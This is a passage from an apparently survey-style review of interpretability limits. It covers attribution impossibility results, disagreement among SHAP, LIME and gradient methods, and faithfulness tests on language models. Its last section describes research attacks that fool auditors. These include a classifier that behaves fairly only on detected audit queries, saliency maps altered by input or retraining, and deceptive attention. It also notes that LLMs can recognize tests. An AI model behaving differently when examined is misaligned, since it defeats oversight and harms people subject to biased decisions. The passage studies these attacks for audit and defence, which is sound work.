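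Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) build a broader theory on that difficulty in their preprint *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could still be the right one, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels. The gradient is highly informative for a linear model, because the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole function. It isn't informative at all if the model could be any bounded differentiable function, because any such function can be changed right next to the input to produce any gradient there, while staying the same elsewhere. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

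The result is less final than that paper's title suggests. It rules out learning much from a single explanation of a model the user knows nothing about. But training doesn't pick a network at random from all differentiable functions, and a user may know that a model is fairly smooth, which makes the gradient informative again.

### What happened with trained networks

A theorem about the least favourable model might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether this one does. They first took a simple class of models, $x\mapsto ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and suitable baselines that average zero, the score has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models.

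They then trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tabular, covering subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the outputs. They tested whether the scores predicted if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

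SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On images, all the methods performed close to chance. The image results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, which may hardly matter to a classifier on its own. But the tabular results show that SHAP's failures aren't limited to functions constructed for a proof.

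The tests suit local methods because they concern small changes. Someone who asks why an applicant scored higher than an average applicant wants a comparison with a distant baseline, which a complete method provides. But it would be a mistake to use that comparison to advise the applicant on what to change.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the goals of interpretability are "not impossible to achieve". They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model until one has the answer. In the example above, a single query at $t=1.1$ distinguishes $f$ from $g$.

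They work out the cost for a common question, whether a feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the output. The user runs the model on $n$ randomly chosen values of the feature within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. If the model ignores the feature, the test never reports an effect. If some value in that range changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$, the test detects this with probability

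$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The limit on the rate is what makes the test work, because a change of size $\varepsilon$ can't hide in an arbitrarily narrow gap between the queries. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 92 percent after five queries. For ten features, such as the ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries are needed to exceed 90 percent, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. The user also needs some bound on $L$.

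Many practical questions require much less than this. A person who wants to know whether a chatbot would still give its answer without the third paragraph of a prompt can find out by deleting the paragraph and comparing the answer's probability with and without it. This takes one extra run, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the paragraphs, and the shortened prompt may be unnatural.

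### Features that are only on or off

The theorem only partly applies to text. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that a feature has a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few. The numbers in a token's embedding do, so the theorem can apply to Integrated Gradients on text. But SHAP usually treats a token such as "Krusty" as either present or absent, so it can't be increased slightly.

Shapley values can mislead about such features too. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. If a prompt contains both words, deleting either one changes the output from 0 to 1. But each word raises the output by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second, so both Shapley values are zero.

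*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives further cases in which exact Shapley values are zero for features that are relevant to a prediction and nonzero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of any number of on-off variables, an irrelevant feature can score higher than a relevant one. Since these are exact values, better approximations wouldn't help.

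How damaging this is depends on what "relevant" means. In these papers, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Take a model that outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and the input $(1,0)$. The value $x_1=1$ guarantees the output by itself, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $-1/8$, because learning that $x_2=0$ makes an output of 1 less likely when $x_1$ is unknown. Shapley values and this logical definition of relevance measure different things, so a Shapley value can mislead someone who uses it to judge whether a feature is relevant in the logical sense.

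### What a Shapley value divides

The Shapley formula divides a payout, but it doesn't determine what the payout is when some features are missing. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, ICML 2020) argues that both usual choices cause problems. The *conditional* choice fills in the missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. The *interventional* choice draws them without regard to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but their Kernel SHAP in effect computes the interventional version, because it assumes the features are independent.

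With the conditional choice, a feature the model never uses can receive credit because it correlates with one the model does use. Some researchers welcome this because it may expose a stand-in for race or sex, while others regard it as a plain error. The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, $A$ and $B$, that average zero and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Each gets half of the output. If the analyst adds a column $C$, an exact copy of $B$, then under Kumar and colleagues' formulas the score of $A$ rises to 2/3, and $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. The predictions haven't changed, but $B$ now looks a quarter as important as $A$. If $B$ is a protected characteristic, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different conclusions.

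The interventional choice never assigns credit to a feature the model doesn't use, but it has the familiar problem of testing the model on unnatural inputs. If a third column is always the product of the first two, filling it in independently will almost always break that rule.

Some proposals use causal knowledge to divide the credit, for instance by giving all of it to a cause and none to its copies, but they require the analyst to know the causes. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people who want an explanation are looking for a fair division of a payout. They don't claim that Shapley values are wrong, since each version has a definite meaning. But the uniqueness proof that seems to make SHAP the only choice applies only after the analyst has chosen a version and a list of features.

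### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Even a perfect attribution describes only one model, and training could have produced another that is just as good. Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers whose paper is a preprint with no stated venue, build their impossibility on this. They consider rankings of features by overall importance and ask for three properties. A *faithful* ranking matches the model's own scores, a *stable* one is the same for every model that training might produce, and a *complete* one contains no ties. ("Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

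If two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A single ranking without ties must place one feature above the other, so it contradicts one of the models. This completes the proof, and the result is unsurprising given the premise that such pairs of models exist. This and the paper's other results were checked with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but can't confirm that the assumptions fit real models.

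For gradient-boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct the remaining errors, their theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature will get $1/(1-0.9^2)\approx5.3$ times as many splits as its rival. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, and they treat the formula as good only to an order of magnitude. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent showed unstable rankings. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models reduced the reversals to below 1 percent, but symmetric features were then reported as tied.

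*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), also a preprint, compared the SHAP feature rankings of four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On data about American defendants, SHAP identified prior convictions as the main reason for a tree-based model's high-risk prediction, but age as the main reason for the logistic regression's.

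Some of that gap may come from the explanation methods rather than the models. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, and Kumar and colleagues class TreeSHAP as conditional and Kernel SHAP as interventional. When he used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. He attributes this to LIME's linear approximation. He may be right, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of using the same method for every model. The models were also less alike than the summary suggests, since all five agreed on only 68 percent of the test cases.

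The two preprints report different results for retraining. Thackshanaramana found perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds, whereas Caraker and colleagues report that new seeds can reverse a ranking. The results probably differ because Thackshanaramana used XGBoost's default settings, which don't sample rows or columns at random, so a new seed normally gives the same model. His neural networks did vary, with an average correlation of only 0.55.

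An explanation of a particular model can still be correct. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. (Different methods can also disagree about a single model, which is a separate problem.) This variation between models isn't a problem for an engineer who has to debug the deployed one, but it matters to someone who treats the explanation as a fact about the world, or to a defendant who wants to know why the decision was justified.

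### Several circuits for one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network runs and where, instead of scoring its inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

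Researchers usually search for an explanation in one of two ways. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that made no errors, and several consistent interpretations of each. The other way is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. Researchers test the match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network and checking whether the outputs still agree.

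Exclusive-or can be computed by algorithms with different intermediate steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepts either. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on their network, and both passed the test perfectly, each in several places.

This disagreement is stronger than the one between equally accurate models, because the explanations conflict even though the network is fixed. Whether the conflict matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or change the network's behaviour can use any explanation that reliably lets them do so, and Méloux and colleagues consider this defensible. Stricter criteria are needed to learn how the network really computes its answer. The enumeration isn't feasible for a language model,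 so the study can't show whether large networks allow more competing explanations or fewer.

When failures are sorted by mechanism, these limits count as inherited, because they do not depend on generative models. The theorem on complete and linear methods requires only functions that a small ReLU network can represent, and the conflicting circuits were found in a network with six hidden neurons. The theorem also gives no reason to expect more failures in larger models, because it has no term for size once the class of models is rich enough. It guarantees that misleading cases exist but does not establish how often training produces them, and the measurements reported here come from tabular models and small image classifiers. The remedy does need more queries for longer inputs, since the worst-case number grows exponentially with the number of features varied together.

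## Disagreement among attribution methods on language models

Suppose that a film review contains the words "dull" and "clumsy", and that either word alone is enough for a classifier to call the review negative. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, the classifier computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

With both words present, the output is 1. The gradient gives both words a score of 0, because the sum is already 2 and a tiny change to either input leaves the output at 1. Deleting one word also gives 0, because the other word keeps the output at 1. Shapley values give each word 0.5, because whichever word is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives each word 0.5, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second.

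LIME's scores fall between these, depending on how much weight it gives each of the four versions of the review (with both words, only the first, only the second, or neither). With equal weights, each word scores 0.5. With weights of 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each version missing one word and 0.1 for the version missing both, each word scores 0.2.

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether the classifier would have stopped calling the review negative without "dull". One half is a reasonable answer for someone who compares the review with one that contains neither word and wants to assign each word a share of the difference. But a user who asks why the classifier called the review negative hasn't chosen between these questions, and may well take two zeros to mean that neither word mattered.

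### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

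All but one of the 25 thought that the raw scores of different methods can't be compared. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Two of them use the whole ranking: the rank correlation, and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. The other four use only the top $k$ features of each method. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features, then

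$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. Suppose one method's top three words for a review are "superb" (+), "thin" (−) and "acting" (+), and another's are "superb" (+), "acting" (+) and "plot" (−). The lists share two of their three words, with matching signs, so feature agreement and sign agreement are both 2/3. Only "superb" is in the same position, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/3.

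The experiments compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The data were records of 4,937 American defendants (seven features each), records of 1,000 German loan applicants (twenty features each), sentences from news articles on four topics, and photographs. The news classifier was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that correctly identified the topic of about 91 percent of test sentences.

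For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning features near the top of one method's list tended to be near the bottom of the other's. On the news sentences, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was about 0.2 to 0.4.

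Sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. For the data on defendants, they ran all 128 combinations of features, which gives exact Shapley values.

On the photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on the choice of feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored outlined regions of each picture, while it was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

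Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may get worse as the number of features grows, which would be a problem for long prompts. But some of their measures of agreement fall automatically as the number of features grows. The table shows the average agreement expected between two random rankings with random signs. The news sentences average about 44 words, and the last column is a hypothetical prompt.

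| Measure | Defendants (top 5 of 7) | News (top 11 of 44) | Long prompt (top 250 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With seven features, two lists of five must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 however much the methods disagree. A rank agreement of 0.1 would be worse than chance on the defendants but several times better than chance on the news sentences. Comparisons between short and long inputs should therefore use the last two measures or subtract the agreement expected by chance.

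In a second survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which one they would rely on. When people saw a disagreement, they picked Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the times it was offered and gradient times input 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were about one explanation matching the person's intuition, which favors the more plausible explanation rather than the more faithful one.

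The paper also reports that 86 percent of responses about everyday work described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That percentage comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) had found the same problem with text classifiers a year earlier, in *Order in the Court*. They used Kendall's tau to compare attention-based explanations, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP for neural networks. Agreement was low, particularly for a Transformer and for tasks that involve pairs of texts. They argued against grading a method by its agreement with others, and the example of the two negative words supports their argument. In that example, the gradient agrees perfectly with deletion, and Shapley values agree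 perfectly with Integrated Gradients, so agreement cannot be used to choose the best method.

### Errors or different questions

Krishna and colleagues lean towards treating disagreement as a sign of error. They suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate, so the methods are more likely to make errors that differ from one another. In support, they found that disagreement on the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement on logistic regression.

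But the methods also disagree on logistic regression, which is simple enough to leave little room for error. Its prediction depends on a weighted sum of the features, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. The gradient and SmoothGrad rank the features by $|w_i|$, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline rank them by $|w_i x_i|$. If the weights are 3 and 1 and the feature values are 0.1 and 2, the first feature has the larger weight, but the second has the larger product (2, compared with 0.3). The two rankings are therefore opposite, although both describe the model correctly.

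The defendant data fit this explanation well. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, for every model they ran on. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly. Independent errors would not be expected to produce this grouping.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey, traces differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to use, which path to follow from the reference to the input, how to perturb the input, and what quantity to pass back through the network. On this view, a plain gradient and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree.

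The taxonomy proposes a protocol for users who find two methods in conflict. They should first check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compare how the methods define a feature's absence and which baselines they use. Next, they should measure each method's approximation error by running the method with a larger budget. They should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches.

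This is good advice, and it would catch many false alarms. LIME's instability from run to run, for example, would show up as approximation error. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further and holds that disagreement is informative only when the methods also share a path and a way of perturbing the input. Two exact methods that share all of these choices will often be the same calculation, so hardly any disagreement could ever count. The claim that methods merely answer different questions then becomes true almost by definition, and it doesn't help the data scientist with the bankruptcy, who still needs to know which question is the right one for a refused loan. (The taxonomy also cites the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that methods must disagree, which the theorem does not show.)

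Changing the model can make the methods agree more. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on three tabular datasets, adding a penalty when the gradient and Integrated Gradients gave different scores. On Californian housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 percent on new examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56 percent, barely above chance, to 79 percent. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of a linear model.

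The penalty probably works by making the network more nearly linear, as Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected. In the two-word example, removing the cap from $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ leaves $x_1+x_2$, and every method then gives both words a score of 1. The explanations agree because the second negative word is no longer redundant in the new model. A bank that can choose its model may reasonably accept this change, but the agreement does not show which explanation of the old model was correct.

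### Methods with preferences of their own

A method might also favour certain positions or words regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this bias using texts with nothing to learn. They generated 20-token sequences, such as random strings of commas and periods, and assigned the labels at random. They then fine-tuned BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on this data ten times each with different random seeds. As intended, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

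For each test sequence, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token got the highest score from each of six methods. Across a thousand sequences, an unbiased method should pick each position about equally often. They measured how far each method departed from this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which here runs from 0 for an even spread to 1. On the strings of commas and periods, the plain gradient had a distance of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated Gradients had distances of only 0.11 and 0.16, but on ModernBERT it favoured periods over commas.

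An even spread is the right standard only if the model itself treats all positions alike. A classifier trained on random labels still produces an output for every text, and that output may really be most sensitive to the first token. Kamp and colleagues reply that methods differ even on the same trained model, so at least some of them must add a bias of their own. That doesn't quite follow, because the gradient and Shapley values also differ on the two-word example, though neither is biased. The experiment does show that a user who reads only the top-scoring word will get answers with a strong pattern that did not come from the labels.

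They also found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the one furthest from an even spread. This held in all six combinations of dataset and model for position, and in four of six for the choice of token. However, the outlier is not necessarily the least trustworthy method. The majority happened to lie nearer to an even spread on this data, but if five methods shared a preference and the sixth did not, the sixth would be the outlier.

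In a second experiment, the classifiers had to detect statements about cause and effect in real sentences, which they did almost perfectly. Each test text consisted of three sentences in one of their six possible orders. A method that picked the same decisive sentence in every order would select the first, middle and last positions equally often. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence. On texts with causal statements, the most biased method was Integrated Gradients for BERT and a version of SHAP for ModernBERT, although Integrated Gradients had been among the least position-biased methods on the artificial data. The preferences therefore depend on the model and task as well as the method, so a fixed adjustment to each method's scores would not correct for them.

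These results make systematic bias a plausible cause of disagreement, but they don't establish how much of the ordinary disagreement it causes. There is better evidence that methods disagree because they answer different questions, since simple algebra predicts which methods will agree on a linear model and the measurements on defendants match. Error also occurs, most clearly when LIME or Kernel SHAP runs with too few samples. A user can tell these three causes apart only by testing an explanation against the specific question it is supposed to answer.

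### Measuring faithfulness on Llama and Mistral

When methods disagree, an obvious way to choose between them is to measure which is more faithful. On models that generate text, the result depends heavily on how one measures. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Huang and Chan, examines "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which other researchers had designed to avoid deleting whole words outright. The soft test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets it to zero. Sufficiency is then

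$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\;D_0-D)}{D_0}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full prompt and for the damaged one, and $D_0$ is the same distance when every embedding is zero. A high score means that the retained tokens were enough to preserve most of the output.

The problem is that a method that gives tokens higher scores on average keeps more of the text. On film reviews given to Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept an average of 80 tokens and reached a sufficiency of 0.132. Integrated Gradients kept 18 tokens and reached 0.089, and attention kept 17 and reached 0.052. Random scores ranked second among the eight methods compared, behind only the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 tokens.

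Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all of them keep the same share $\pi$ of the text:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the tokens on average, and squaring the scores lowers that share to 36 percent without changing their order. The evaluation then repeats the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarizes the results as the area under a curve.

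With this control, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency on the film reviews, but the real methods became hard to tell apart. Averaged over five datasets, seven of the eight had sufficiency scores within about 0.02 of each other on both Llama and Mistral, and no method scored best on both.

The methods ranked differently on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but several established methods did worse than random scores. On short sentences from film reviews, random scores did better than every attribution method on one of the two models.

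The methods mostly beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text on average, or removed more than half when measuring comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need a lot of context to do the task, or that the methods may rank the top few words in the wrong order. The second problem would be more serious, because a user who looks at a heat map mainly sees those few words. The damaged prompts in this test are also still unnatural inputs for the model.

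Generated text makes it harder to know whether two attribution methods are comparable. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that how similar two methods look doesn't always show whether they address the same question. For example, two heat maps over the same prompt can explain different aspects of the output.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Another family of methods scores the documents a model was trained on instead of the words in its input, for example to find which training examples led a chatbot to a particular answer. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 such methods on language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five tasks and had every method score 1,000 documents for each model and task.

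Four of the methods use gradients to estimate roughly whether training on a document would push the model toward the answer. Three compare the model's internal states for the document and the answer. Two use a separate embedding model to measure how similar the texts are, and three only count shared words, as a search engine might. The methods mostly clustered by the kind of information they use, and agreement between clusters was low. For example, word counts often depended on standard phrases in the prompts, while gradients and embeddings tended to group examples with similar tasks or answer formats.

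Besides rank correlations, Schoenegger and Roth used a prediction test. For random pairs of documents, they used one method's scores to predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent (chance is 50 percent) only for methods of the same kind. Gradient methods were quite good at predicting the pairwise rankings of a related method that also uses second derivatives, although the average rank correlation between them was negligible. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking.

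There is a less favourable explanation. For each answer, the test fits a new rule with a single coefficient, which may be negative. If one method exactly reverses the other's ranking, the rule learns to pick the document with the lower score and is right every time. Leaving aside ties and sampling error, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau for that answer. An accuracy of 75 percent thus requires a tau of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is nevertheless close to zero, positive and negative values must be cancelling out, so the two methods rank the documents similarly for some answers and in roughly opposite orders for others. Someone who used the cheaper method as a substitute would sometimes get the least influential documents at the top of the list.

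### Comparing classifiers with generative models

These studies don't show that disagreement has grown as models moved from classifying text to writing it, because they measured different things. The text studies by Neely and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues, and Kamp and colleagues all used classifiers. Huang and Chan used generative models, but they measured how faithful each method is, not how well the methods agree.

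Schoenegger and Roth report considerably lower rank correlations than Pezeshkpour and colleagues found in 2021 for BERT models. The two studies differ in their tasks, training procedures and many of their methods, so the type of model is only one possible cause of the gap. In Schoenegger and Roth's own experiments, the choice of model made little practical difference to how well the methods agreed. These methods score training documents, so even a clear result would not answer the question for methods that score words.

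Huang and Chan tested attribution methods on the same models with three classification datasets and two free-text datasets, which allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of task. The best method's sufficiency exceeded that of random scores by 0.045 to 0.157 on classification and by 0.107 to 0.161 on free text, depending on the dataset and model. Selecting the best of eight methods inflates these differences somewhat, and the datasets differ in more than the kind of output. Still, these results show no sign that attribution methods do worse when the model generates free text.

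A simple experiment could directly test whether a generative model makes attribution methods disagree more. Researchers could give the same reviews to a BERT classifier and to Llama and explain the score for "negative" in both, using the same words as features and the same substitute for a missing word. They could then compare the rank correlations between methods for the two models. Repeating the experiment on Llama's longer replies would separate the effect of the model from the effect of generating text.

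None of the studies described here includes that experiment, so they give no direct evidence that generative models amplify the disagreement. The disagreement itself is inherited, since it occurs even with a function of two words and researchers had measured it on text classifiers by 2021.

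## From manipulated explanations to models that recognize a test

The attribution methods in the last section disagreed even though nobody was trying to mislead anyone. But a company with a discriminatory model has a reason to want a misleading explanation, and in 2019 and 2020 several research groups showed how to produce one. In one of these attacks, a classifier makes fair decisions only when someone is examining it. Large language models now raise a similar worry because they can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use.

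### Hiding a biased classifier from LIME and SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) imagine an organization that wants to use a biased classifier for bail or credit decisions. A regulator can submit cases and see the decisions but can't look inside the classifier. To find out whether race affects the decisions, the regulator runs LIME or SHAP. These methods submit altered cases to the classifier, many of which are easy to spot. LIME, for instance, adds random noise to the numbers in a record, so a defendant may end up with 2.4 prior convictions.

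The attack uses this difference. A biased classifier $f$ decides real cases, a harmless classifier $\psi$ answers the artificial ones, and a detector chooses between them:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The detector is an ordinary classifier trained on real records and altered copies of them. If it works well, LIME and SHAP describe $\psi$, while $f$ makes the decisions that affect people.

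Slack and colleagues tested the attack on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, crime figures for 1,994 American communities and records of 1,000 German loan applicants. Their biased classifier used only the sensitive feature, so both methods ranked that feature first before the attack. The harmless classifier used a decoy, which was an invented feature unrelated to race for the American datasets and the loan rate as a percentage of income for the German one. The table shows how often the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place.

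| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | not tested |

When the harmless classifier used two decoy features, LIME ranked them in the top two for nearly every case. Race came third about as often as any other feature.

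The paper's introduction claims that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature for any test case. This is too strong, because SHAP still ranked race first for 16 percent of the defendants with one decoy. The combined classifier made the same decisions as the biased one on all real cases when it was built to fool LIME, but on only 75 to 91 percent of them when it was built to fool SHAP. An organization hiding its bias from SHAP would therefore have had to give up some of its biased decisions.

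LIME withstood the attack until the detector was fairly accurate (an F1 score of about 0.8), then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at a score of about 0.45, but gradually. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an attacker has to know or guess which method the regulator will use. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the defendant data and got nearly identical results.

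### Altered images, retrained networks and hidden attention

An attacker can also leave the model alone and alter the input. Ghorbani and colleagues had used small changes to a photograph to disrupt its saliency map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the map would show. Starting from a photograph $x$ and a target map $h^t$, they searched for an altered photograph $x'$ that minimizes

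$$\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the saliency map, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. In this way they gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. Another photograph's map spelled out a sentence announcing the manipulation. They attacked 100 photographs for each of six methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. The changes were hardly visible, and the predicted class never changed.

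Like Ghorbani and colleagues, they trace the problem to curvature. They analyse networks that replace each ReLU, which has a sharp corner, with a rounded function of sharpness $\beta$. As the input moves a distance $d$ along a surface of constant output, the gradient, rescaled to length one, can change by at most $\beta C d$, where $C$ depends on the network's weights. They therefore suggest computing the explanation with a smaller $\beta$. Smoothing in this way recovered the original maps, and the smoothed maps were harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. But the explanation then describes a smoother network than the one that classified the photograph.

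Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained the network instead, which changed its maps for all photographs at once. They added a term to the usual training objective that penalized maps for differing from the ones they wanted. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet50 network to make its GradCAM maps highlight the frame of every picture. By their measure, this succeeded for 97.3 percent of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, while the network's accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 74.2 percent. They also tried to swap the maps for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both, which worked well on one network and hardly at all on another.

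To check whether the retrained networks had stopped using the objects in the pictures, Heo and colleagues altered pixels in the order given by the original map and then in the order given by the manipulated one. The first order affected the original and retrained networks almost identically. The second had less effect than altering pixels at random. The retrained network evidently still relied on much the same pixels, although the new map highlighted others.

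GradCAM passed the 2018 randomization tests because its maps depend on the network's weights. Heo and colleagues exploited this dependence, since whoever trains the network chooses its weights.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains theoretically why this kind of retraining is possible. Suppose two columns of a dataset, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal. The models $x_1$ and $x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$ then give the same output for every real record, whatever the value of $c$. But their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1+c,\,-c)$, so the model's owner can choose almost any explanation by choosing $c$. Similarly, real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so a model's outputs on them don't determine its slope in many directions that lead away from them.

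For attention, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained text classifiers with the added penalty

$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

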